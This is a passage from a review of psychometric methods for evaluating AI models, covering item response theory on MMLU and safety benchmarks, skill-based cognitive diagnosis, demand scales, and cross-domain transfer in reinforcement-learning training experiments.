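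The paper's headline conclusion, that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts, goes further than these results support. It rests largely on a second analysis, which predicted difficulty from features of the question text, such as sentence structure and the density of names. The features explained about 7% of the variation in difficulty among STEM items and 4% among the others. A joint test of whether the features affect difficulty differently in the two groups was marginal under the strictest method (p = 0.06). Even a clear difference would show only that different things make STEM and other questions hard, not that AI models have separate abilities for answering them.

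A supplementary analysis by Paquin and Jain bears more directly on δ. They sorted AI models into ten bands of ability and looked within each band for items that one family of models passed more often than another, which psychometricians call *differential item functioning*. When each family was compared with Llama, 42.9% of items showed a difference for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. These proportions are large, but each family consists mainly of modified copies of a few originals, and copies share quirks. The 1,000 AI models cover only 50 combinations of family and size. STEM items were about seven percentage points more likely to show a family difference. This fits narrower skills slightly better than isolated quirks, which would not be expected to cluster in one group of subjects.

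### Some subjects hang together better than others

A single MMLU score can hide large differences between the benchmark's 57 subjects. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fitted a separate statistical model to each subject. Their *fractional-response* method uses the probability an AI model gave to the correct option where this was recorded, so an AI model that is 90% sure of the right answer gets more credit than one that is 40% sure. For other records, it uses only whether the answer was right or wrong. This let them combine 6,544 entries from two leaderboards.

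They then calculated the eigenvalues of the correlations between items. The table gives the three subjects with the highest average discrimination and the three with the lowest. Difficulties are in standard deviations of ability, with 0 as the average AI model's ability.

| Subject | Average discrimination | Median difficulty | Variance on first component | First eigenvalue ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
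| High school government and politics | 1.93 | −0.94 | 63% | 10.8 |
| Miscellaneous | 1.88 | −0.93 | 61% | 10.6 |
| High school psychology | 1.87 | −0.90 | 64% | 12.7 |
| College mathematics | 0.24 | 1.19 | 28% | 3.3 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.17 | 2.11 | 26% | 1.7 |
| High school mathematics | 0.16 | 2.33 | 21% | 1.9 |

One dimension dominates in psychology, but in abstract algebra the second component is more than half as large as the first. This difference may be due to the difficulty of the items rather than to psychology being one skill and algebra several. The mathematics items were so hard for these AI models (see the difficulty column) that many answers were probably guesses, and 46 of the 100 algebra items did not separate strong from weak AI models at all.

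Guessing alone, though, would not produce a second component as large as the one in algebra, which accounts for about 15% of the variance. AI models that can't work out an answer may choose one option letter more often than the others, which would make results correlate across items whose correct answer has that letter. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists this kind of label bias, formatting and leaked test data among the factors other than capability that can affect benchmark answers. Takayama and Shimizu call their figures exploratory. A fair test of whether algebra is one skill needs AI models that can do some algebra.

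They also found a difference between model families in government and politics. Models with the same estimated ability gave different average probabilities to the correct answers, and most of those with higher averages derived from Mistral. The ability estimate gives more weight to discriminating items, so the Mistral group did relatively well on the less discriminating ones. The group may have had different knowledge or expressed its confidence differently.

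### The same questions in other languages

Translating an item helps show where its difficulty comes from, because a sum is the same in Swahili as in English. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 AI models, and 400 MMLU questions in seven languages to 103 models. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter item response formulas separately in each language.

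The order of the items by difficulty agreed moderately between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.50 for the mathematics problems and 0.52 for MMLU. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian on the mathematics problems but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination was only weakly correlated between languages, at about 0.10 on average. Within a language, estimates from one half of the AI models agreed well with estimates from the other half, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between languages.

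In a language that small AI models read poorly, a mathematics problem may mostly test reading, and different items will then separate strong from weak models. Science and medical questions kept their order of difficulty better than the other MMLU subjects (0.59 against 0.49), perhaps because their content depends less on language. Dhar and colleagues also found that, after allowing for some languages being harder overall, particular items still shifted in difficulty relative to English. These shifts were for the AI models as a group, so they are not evidence that abilities are isolated.

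Question difficulty is more consistent between generations of AI models than between languages. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of the English MMLU questions from 99 early AI models and again from 606 more recent ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83.

### Safety benchmarks: clearly more than one dimension

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues began with 192 AI models and 5,255 items that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. These items measure propensities more than capabilities. The team estimated each model's "ability" on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

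HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard are at opposite ends of the strictness factor. AI models that scored well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness (correlation of 0.01).

The evidence for exactly three dimensions is weaker than the evidence against just one. The team also fitted item response models directly to the answers, and two dimensions gave the best balance of fit and complexity by their criterion. Adding a second dimension improved predictions for held-out AI models by the equivalent of raising the probability assigned to a typical answer from 60% to 61.3%. A third dimension added less than half as much. The second dimension helped about 60 times as much per answer as in the MMLU audit. That ratio is rough because the two studies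 held out data differently, but the difference in method is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Even a single safety benchmark may not measure one thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81 AI models' answers to 398 HarmBench items. The table shows the geometric mean probability that each statistical model assigned to answers not used to fit it, converted from the model's prediction error.

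| Statistical model | Probability given to held-out answers |
|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter formula | 63% |
| One ability, with a floor for each item | 72% |
| Two to ten unlabelled abilities | 75% |
| Three abilities, by kind of request | 77% |
| Seven abilities, by topic of harm | 77% |

The three kinds are direct requests, requests within a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted works. About 70% of the improvement in log-loss from the first row to the fourth came from letting each item have a floor while keeping a single ability, rather than from separating the three kinds. An analyst who compares a model with several abilities only to the plainest one-ability formula will therefore overstate the evidence for several abilities.

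Stewart and colleagues also compared AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same overall tendency to refuse, and found that the two companies' models still differed on a handful of items. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on their tendency to refuse the relevant kind of request instead of on the whole test, as one would expect if the leftover successes belonged to narrower dispositions that several items share. But the analysis included only 21 models from one company and 11 from the other, so it could easily have missed real differences on single items.

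### How far to trust the estimates

Psychometricians developed IRT for exams with perhaps a few dozen questions and thousands of test-takers, whereas AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a hundred or so test-takers, many of them related models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether IRT methods still work in this setting. They simulated answers under 18,000 conditions, using realistic item properties and abilities from six benchmarks, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered those values. One was a neural network method of the kind that *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) had proposed for language models.

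Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that scale could produce unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. This affects much of the evidence above. Paquin and Jain used variational inference, one of the four methods in the simulations. So did Stewart and colleagues, who had only 81 AI models.

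Discrimination is especially hard to estimate reliably. If every stronger AI model in a small group happens to pass an item and every weaker one fails it, the fit keeps improving as the estimated discrimination grows, so the estimate has no upper limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this unreliability by splitting their set of AI models in half. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other.

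One remedy is to add prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, which raised the 28% to 68%. Another is to get more information from each answer. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 AI models with recorded probabilities to a sample of 100 improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 models with only right-or-wrong records. That result assumes that both kinds of record measure the same thing. This was doubtful in their real data, because the 22 AI models with both kinds tended to get higher ability estimates from the right-or-wrong records.

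More AI models also help, if they really differ from one another. Paquin and Jain estimated difficulties from two separate groups of 500 models, and the estimates correlated at 0.99. But both groups contained models from the same families, so the agreement is weaker evidence of how the items would behave for an unfamiliar AI model.

A different defence concerns the use of a single ability. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) hypothesise that one dimension may suit language models, even though it does not suit people, because language models all learn by predicting internet text. They wrote before Jiang and colleagues published their critique. If AI models differ mainly in how well they have learned the same task, a single scale could capture most of the differences between them. The correlation of 0.965 in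 MMLU fits this hypothesis well, but the safety benchmarks do not, possibly because refusals depend heavily on later training, where developers make different choices. The hypothesis also doesn't address estimation error, since an analyst can be right to assume one ability and still measure it badly.

### Why a short test can predict a long one

The best-known use of IRT on AI models has been to shorten benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that two early projects, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, cut capability benchmarks to 1% to 3% of their items while preserving the ranking of AI models. According to the online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, metabench kept less than 3% of 28,632 items from six benchmarks. The fact that so few items can stand in for the rest may suggest that the items share a skill.

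If a few items predict a benchmark's total score, that need not mean an AI model has a coherent skill, because a total is easy to predict from any fair sample, even when the model has only memorised some of the answers. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, random sets of 100 items missed the full score by an average of 4.9 points on WinoGrande, 2.1 on TruthfulQA and 2.4 on HellaSwag. The tinyBenchmarks selections, which were about as long, missed by 5.0, 2.5 and 1.9 points respectively.

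A short test can predict a total score even when the total doesn't measure anything coherent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench and another benchmark that rewards refusal with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering. The AI models' abilities on the three benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.18, yet 25 well-chosen items reproduced the ranking on the combined score with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that all three benchmarks rewarded refusal, raised this to 0.96. A shared trait therefore makes a total easier to predict but isn't necessary for predicting it. To establish that items share a skill, researchers have to decide beforehand which items belong together, then show that this grouping predicts particular held-out items better than overall ability and item difficulty can.

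## Sorting questions by skill: does a skill label predict success?

To use a cognitive diagnosis model, an analyst first decides which items share a skill and records this in a Q-matrix. The model then estimates from the answers which skills each test-taker has. Several teams have fitted such models to AI benchmarks, often using a language model to assign the skill labels.

### From answers to a skill profile

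The best-known cognitive diagnosis model is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that an AI model either has or lacks each skill, and that it needs every skill an item requires. Let ηᵢⱼ be 1 if AI model i has all the skills that item j requires, and 0 if it lacks at least one. With slip sⱼ and guess gⱼ,

P(correct) = (1 − sⱼ)^ηᵢⱼ × gⱼ^(1 − ηᵢⱼ).

With a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.25, an AI model has a 90% chance of success if it has all the required skills and a 25% chance if it lacks any of them, no matter how many.

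Suppose an AI model passes an algebra item, fails a geometry item, and fails an item that needs both skills. If all four combinations of the two skills were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities.

| Skills | Chance of these three results | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| Algebra only | 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.506 | 75% |
| Geometry only | 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.019 | 3% |
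| Neither | 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.141 | 21% |

The chance of success is then about 75% on another algebra item and 28% on another geometry item. A statistical model that assumes a single ability would predict the same chance for both items if they were equally hard.

Having all the skills an item is labelled with predicts success on some items but not others. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle about people trading books that 74% of AI models with both required skills solved, compared with 33% and 22% of models with only one or the other. On another item, which combined a word limit with writing in Urdu, 97% of models with only the word-count skill succeeded, compared with 93% of those with both skills.

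They therefore use a neural version of cognitive diagnosis. Each AI model has a mastery between 0 and 1 for every skill, and each item has a difficulty for every skill. The program subtracts difficulty from mastery, multiplies the result by the item's discrimination, and sets it to zero for skills the item does not need. A small neural network turns these numbers into a predicted chance of success. Its weights can't be negative, so higher mastery never lowers that chance. The network can also learn how far one skill makes up for another.

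### A hundred named skills

SkillEval covers 3,811 AI models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks on competition mathematics, reasoning puzzles, graduate science, multi-step stories, and instruction following. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, listed the skills needed to answer each question. A clustering program then grouped the 13,276 different phrases it produced into 100 skills by meaning.

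Three engineering graduates checked 780 question-skill pairs. For 83.6% of the pairs, a majority agreed that the question required the skill. They did not check whether the labels had missed any required skills.

Arda and colleagues trained the statistical model five times from different random starting points. For a typical skill, the AI models' mastery estimates from two runs correlated at 0.96. In their comparison model, IRTNet, which gives each AI model hundreds of unlabelled abilities, the estimates did not correlate between runs. Even after the best possible rotation, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.43. A useful skill profile needs stable estimates, but stability is weak evidence that the skills are real. Every run used the same Q-matrix, which fixed what each estimate referred to, so a random Q-matrix might also have given stable estimates.

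Prediction is a harder test. The table gives each statistical model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The middle column covers items for which the statistical models had data on other AI models' answers, and the last column covers new items.

| Statistical model | Known items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter formula | 0.862 | cannot predict |
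| IRTNet, 232 to 1,024 unlabelled abilities | 0.814 to 0.817 | 0.750 to 0.754 |
| SkillEval, 100 named skills | 0.817 | 0.722 |

On known items, the two-parameter formula, which assumes a single ability, predicted success better than both of the more detailed statistical models. It estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination directly from answers, whereas the other two infer them from the question's text. As in the ASSISTments studies, knowing how hard each item is mattered more than dividing the subject finely. The formula loses this advantage on new items because it has no answers to estimate from.

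### What the gap on new items means

On new items, SkillEval's AUC was 0.22 above chance, nearly nine-tenths of IRTNet's 0.25. This suggests that named skills account for much, but not all, of the structure in the answers. However, AUC also depends on how well each statistical model estimates difficulty, which is unrelated to whether AI models have separate skills. IRTNet has at least 34 times as many parameters as SkillEval, so part of its lead may come from better estimates of difficulty.

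Arda and colleagues also tested how much skill profiles add to predictions based on question difficulty alone. They took 200 AI models that the statistical model had not seen and first gave them all the same average profile, so that the forecasts could reflect only which questions were harder in general. The AUC, calculated within each AI model's answers and then averaged, was 0.682. Estimating a separate profile for each AI model from its answers to 7,618 items raised this only to 0.693. The separate profiles improved predictions of an AI model's benchmark scores much more than predictions of which questions it would get right, reducing the average error in predicted scores from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

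Choosing an AI model for each question is a better test of the profiles, because a question's general difficulty doesn't help to choose between AI models. The AI models SkillEval chose answered 65.7% of new items correctly, compared with 63.1% for those IRTNet chose and 61.6% for the AI model with the best overall record. AI models therefore have different strengths that a skill profile can detect. But much of the gain comes from differences between whole benchmarks. The AI model with the best overall record solved only 37.5% of the mathematics items, while the one that the two-parameter formula ranked first solved 53.0%. Using whichever of these two did better on each benchmark would give about 64.1% overall without any skill labels, although this rule requires knowing the results in advance.

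Arda and colleagues also checked what the skill estimates add to simpler scores. For each of the 41 skills with enough new items, they correlated estimated mastery with accuracy on the new items, controlling for the AI models' earlier accuracy. They then shuffled the new items' skill labels within each benchmark and repeated the analysis.

| Earlier accuracy removed | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
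|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| On each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| On each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | – |

Skill labels help predict success beyond what an item's benchmark already predicts. The skills may be real, but in these data the labels add almost nothing to the subtasks that the benchmarks' designers had already chosen, such as a particular kind of puzzle.

The labels also failed to predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks. When the team left the story and instruction benchmarks out of training, their combined AUC was 0.469, slightly worse than chance. On the instruction benchmark, choosing AI models by their skills did worse than choosing at random (41.0% against 43.7%). Fifteen of the 100 skills had no training items, but only 23% of the instruction items needed any of those skills, so missing skills can't explain the whole failure.

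### Letting the answers correct the labels

SkillEval treats its Q-matrix as fixed, so it cannot correct a wrong label. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, instead use the text to set initial labels, which can then be revised using the models' answers. They analysed 2,765 AI models and 903 hard competition mathematics problems. A language model converted each problem and its solution into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorted the problems into 28 groups, each treated as a skill.

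The method gives each entry of this first Q-matrix a 90% chance of being right. It then repeatedly updates the AI models' skills, the Q-matrix, and the slip and guess values of a DINA model. With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles, so the program changes one entry at a time instead of considering them all.

One problem asks for the possible values of a + b when x² + ax + b = 0 and ax² + bx + 1 = 0 share a root r. The first Q-matrix listed it under complex numbers, probably because the solution uses r³ = 1. The fitted Q-matrix replaced that label with equation-solving and a skill called "range of functions". Equation-solving describes the work better, since the solver never has to calculate with complex numbers, but the relevance of "range of functions" is less clear.

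In simulations, the method usually recovered more than 95% of the Q-matrix entries, but the simulations assumed that DINA was correct and that having the required skills raised the chance of success by at least 40 percentage points. In the real data, even after the labels were corrected using the answers, AI models with all the required skills had only about an even chance of success on average, compared with 15% for the others. Liu and colleagues report no predictions for held-out items, so it is unknown whether the corrected labels would predict new answers better than the original ones.

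### Accounting questions written to order

Another way to get good labels is to choose the skills first and then write the questions. For *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 70 concepts from the Chinese exam for certified accountants, and finance specialists wrote three questions on each. Of the 30 AI models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ByteDance's Doubao both scored 84%, but Gemini was stronger on topics such as leases and Doubao on long-term investment and financing.

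Claude 3.5 got all six questions on two of the concepts wrong. Five auditing experts labelled these questions without seeing the original labels, and four of them assigned every question to the intended concept. A missing skill would produce this kind of consistent failure, but this is a single case, selected because the diagnosis had flagged it.

The evidence for the method as a whole is weaker. Its AUC of 0.987 measures how well it reproduces the answers used to fit it. Some of its diagnoses are also hard to believe. GLM-4, which answered 63% of the questions correctly, was diagnosed as having mastered 40 concepts, while the Doubao version that answered 84% correctly was diagnosed as having mastered only 34. If GLM-4 had answered every question on its 40 concepts correctly, it would have been right on only about 12 of the other 90 questions. It is more likely that the mastery scores are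 not comparable between AI models.

### Rating how much of each skill a task demands

A Q-matrix records which skills each item needs, but not how much of each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad-level test. Both test mathematical reasoning, so that label alone would not predict the difference in scores.

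*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, replaces yes-or-no labels with *demand scales*. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general capacities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a person. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

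The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. But the paper gives a famous false-belief puzzle that most schoolchildren can solve as a possible example of level 4 for understanding other minds. The scales still need calibrating against real people.

An AI model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items that demand no more than that level on the other scales. Unlike abilities in item response theory, these scores don't depend on which other AI models are in the study. The 15 AI models' knowledge scores depended mostly on their size. Models trained to work through problems step by step scored higher on reasoning and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds. If different kinds of development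 raise different abilities, that is some evidence that the abilities are separate.

To predict whether an AI model would answer a question correctly, the researchers trained a random forest for each model on the questions' ratings. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler method based on word meanings. On familiar tasks, the random forests and the language model both reached an average AUC of 0.84. On tasks left out of training, the random forests reached 0.81, the language model 0.79 and the simpler method 0.74. When whole benchmarks were new, the random forests reached 0.75, while the AUCs of the other two methods fell much further. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure probably comes from the AUCs for those two models on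 familiar tasks, 0.882 and 0.870, but an AUC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are right.

The scales carried over to new benchmarks much better than SkillEval's labels did, though the two studies used different benchmarks and prediction methods. The scales may mainly capture difficulty. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic, so any rating that separates hard tasks from easy ones will predict many of its successes and failures. It is also unclear how many scales are needed. An earlier version of the paper reported that 11 broad scales, or even the six most informative, predicted about as well as the full set, but the *Nature* version reports that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power.

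### Comparing grain sizes for AI models

These studies differ in their items, AI models and methods, so comparing their results can't show which grain size is best. To find out, an evaluator would need to fit several divisions to the same answers, starting with a single ability and making the division finer at each step. When predicting success on new items, she should also use the same difficulty estimates for every division, so that none predicts better just because its difficulty estimates are more accurate.

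1. Fit one ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item.
2. Give each AI model a separate ability for each benchmark.
3. Replace the benchmarks with a few broad skills, such as reading and calculation, that can apply across benchmarks.
4. Divide these into dozens or hundreds of fine skills.
5. Ask every question several times and add an effect for each combination of AI model and item.

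She compares predictions for held-out items across steps 1 to 4. If abilities form fine-grained skills, step 4 should give the best predictions. If there is only a single ability, predictions should improve little after step 1.

Step 5 needs a different test, because an effect that belongs to one item can't predict another. The evaluator has to hold back some of the repeated answers instead. Suppose the fine skills give an AI model a 50% chance on each of many items, and she asks each item ten times. If only luck remains, the number of passes per item has a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the AI model always passes half of the items and always fails the rest, the variance is 25. In general, the variance is

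2.5 + 90v,

where v is the variance of the AI model's true chances across items. An observed variance of 7 would give v = 0.05, so the true chances would typically differ from the forecast by about 22 percentage points. A large v means that the skills have missed something stable, which could be memory for single items or a still finer skill.

She also needs a random Q-matrix as a control, with as many skills and as many items per skill as the real one. She should shuffle the labels within benchmarks and among items of similar difficulty, so that the real labels can't outperform the random ones just because they sort items by subject or difficulty. She has to refit the statistical model to each shuffled Q-matrix, as Feng and colleagues did with their 78 skills.

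Published studies cover parts of this comparison.

| Step | Closest published result |
|---|---|
| One ability | On known items, it predicted better than 100 named skills in SkillEval |
| One ability per benchmark | Predicted held-out answers better than one general factor in Hardy and colleagues' data |
| Broad skills | Two abilities barely improved on one in Paquin and Jain's study of MMLU |
| Fine skills | Going from 50 to 500 skills left SkillEval's AUC on new items between 0.716 and 0.721 |
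| Effects of single items | Kuang and colleagues collected ten replies per question but averaged them |
| Random Q-matrix | Arda and colleagues shuffled labels on the new items but kept mastery estimates from the real ones |

None of these studies carries out the whole sequence on one set of answers. The flat result from 50 to 500 skills comes closest to comparing grain sizes, and it doesn't support the idea that finer labels predict better. But it starts at 50, so it can't show whether five skills, or one, would predict just as well.

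### Does the label follow the topic or the process?

A language model that labels a question has to infer the required skill from the question's text, so it may label the topic instead of what the solver has to do. SkillEval's example items for the skill "quadratic formula" include finding where √(√(x² − 16) − 3) is defined, and finding the largest value of (a + b)/a when a and b lie in given ranges. Neither needs the quadratic formula. GPT-4o-mini's input also included the name of each item's benchmark and subtask, which may be one reason the skills added so little to subtask scores.

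Showing the labeller the solution changes the labels considerably. Arda and colleagues relabelled 2,470 mathematics and science items with and without the solution. Two sets of labels made from the question alone had a word overlap of 0.73, but the overlap between labels made with and without the solution was only 0.37. Another language model compared the two kinds and rated neither better overall, though this tested only which labels looked better. A more useful test would fit the statistical model with each set and see which predicts held-out items better.

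Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that it may be circular for a language model to rate the demands of questions that test language models. They reply that the rater only applies criteria written by human experts, and that its ratings agree well with experts' own. This is a good reason to think the ratings aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the AI model under test uses the rated skills. People and language models can agree on how a person would solve a problem while the tested model solves it some other way.

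An evaluator can separate topic from process by writing items in which the two conflict. She could take the forward and backward circle exercises described earlier (finding an area and finding a radius) and add matching sets for the area and side of a square. Topic labels would group the two circle sets, while process labels would group the two sets that require working backward with a square root. After adjusting for overall ability and difficulty, she can look at AI models that do unexpectedly badly at finding a radius. If they also do badly at finding the side of a square, the process label is the better predictor. If they instead do badly at finding a circle's area, their strengths follow topics, and the topic label is the better predictor.

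## Training experiments: does learning one task improve another?

An AI model that does badly at finding both the radius of a circle and the side of a square may lack a single skill that both tasks need, or it may lack two separate skills because its developer had little training data on either kind of problem. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can train a copy of the model on radius problems alone and test whether it also gets better at squares. The copy and the original have the same developer, size and earlier training, so these factors, which complicate correlations across AI models, can't explain a difference between the two.

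### The transfer table

To compare many subjects, researchers train a separate copy of an AI model on each one and test every copy on all of them. The results form a *transfer table*, with a row for each training subject and a column for each test. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made one for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, in *When Domains Interact*. They used 5,000 problems from each of four subjects: mathematics, science, logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, and a mixture of 36 other kinds of puzzle.

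Training used reinforcement learning. The AI model wrote eight answers to each problem, a program scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
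| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Some tests leave more room for improvement than others, so it helps to divide each gain by what direct practice achieves on the same test:

transfer ratio from A to B = (gain on B from training on A) / (gain on B from training on B).

A ratio of 1 means training on another task helps as much as training on the task itself, and a negative ratio means the other training does harm. The ratio is 9.01 / 76.56 ≈ 0.12 from mathematics to logic and 24.2 / 25.7 ≈ 0.94 from logic to mathematics.

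Small differences between these ratios mean little. All four copies came from the same AI model, but their first recorded mathematics scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. Using the average starting score for every copy changes the ratio of 0.94 to 0.79.

If training raised only a single general ability, the rows would be proportional to one another, so the ratio of the gain in logic to the gain in mathematics would be the same in each. That ratio was 0.35 after mathematics training and 3.2 after logic training. It also differed between the copies trained on science (0.17) and on puzzles (0.70), which had practised neither mathematics nor logic, so copies learning their own tasks does not fully explain the variation. These results are hard to reconcile with the extreme form of Epoch AI's "deep" world.

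The gain in the science column is poor evidence that training on mathematics helps with science. Questions in the science test, GPQA, have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. All the copies started between 8% and 11%, which suggests that many of their answers were incomplete or unreadable. The copy trained on mathematics reached 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing.

Yang and colleagues also trained copies on two subjects in sequence. A copy trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, and further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. Training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%. If the two subjects drew mainly on the same skill, training on mathematics should not have lowered the science score so much.

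### Which subjects gain from training elsewhere

The difference between mathematics and logic also appears in larger models. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose after training in other domains. Scores in logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables rose mainly after training on the same kind of problem.

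Even "mathematics" was too broad a category to predict transfer. Training in other domains readily improved results on MATH500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, but helped much less on AIME, a harder competition. Similarly, training outside programming helped more with basic programming exercises than with contest problems.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter AI model on all six domains. It scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who owns what. Two models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, with a focus on mathematics, scored 1.0% and 0.6%.

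Using larger models does not seem to remove this limit. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. The models improved on unfamiliar mathematics tests, from school arithmetic to competitions, but only marginally on programming and science. The larger models got worse at zebra logic puzzles. Even the largest model is small compared with current frontier systems, so the result may not hold for them.

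Other researchers report much larger gains across domains. For *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate unlimited new problems, so an AI model can't succeed by remembering the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on algorithmic tasks, which involve following procedures and searching for solutions. The model's algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. However, training on algebra lowered the score on abstract grid puzzles by 2.3 points.

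These gains can't be turned into transfer ratios, because the team used a different set of algebra problems to measure the effect of algebra training. The geometry score of 0.8% is also suspiciously low. Before training, the same AI model scored 48.5% on MATH, a collection of competition problems that includes geometry, so the low score may partly reflect answers in the wrong form. Stojanovski and colleagues report accuracy separately from the reward for correct formatting, but a checker may still mark a right answer wrong if it can't parse the answer.

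Transfer also depends on the AI model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen and a Llama model of similar size on their own algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. Qwen's score on MATH rose by 9.7 points and Llama's by 1.1. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. Only Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, which may explain part of the difference. A transfer ratio measured on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the ratio for another. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method that measures transfer between domains and uses it to choose what to train on.

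Agent tasks have given the least encouraging results. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in four simulated environments: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and laboratory experiments (SciWorld). The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
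|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every copy improved greatly in the environment it was trained in and got worse in the other three. Household chores (ALFWorld) and laboratory work (SciWorld) both involve moving objects around rooms, yet the transfer ratio from ALFWorld to SciWorld is −8.0 / 20.2 ≈ −0.40. Training on shopping or box-pushing lowered performance on laboratory work by less.

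Some of the loss seems to come from copies adapting too closely to the descriptions they saw in training. When Liu, Guan and colleagues added irrelevant details to the shopping pages, the copy trained on them scored 25.8% on household chores, compared with 17.0% without the added details. The higher score was also above the copy's score before training. Adding details did not help with every combination of environments.

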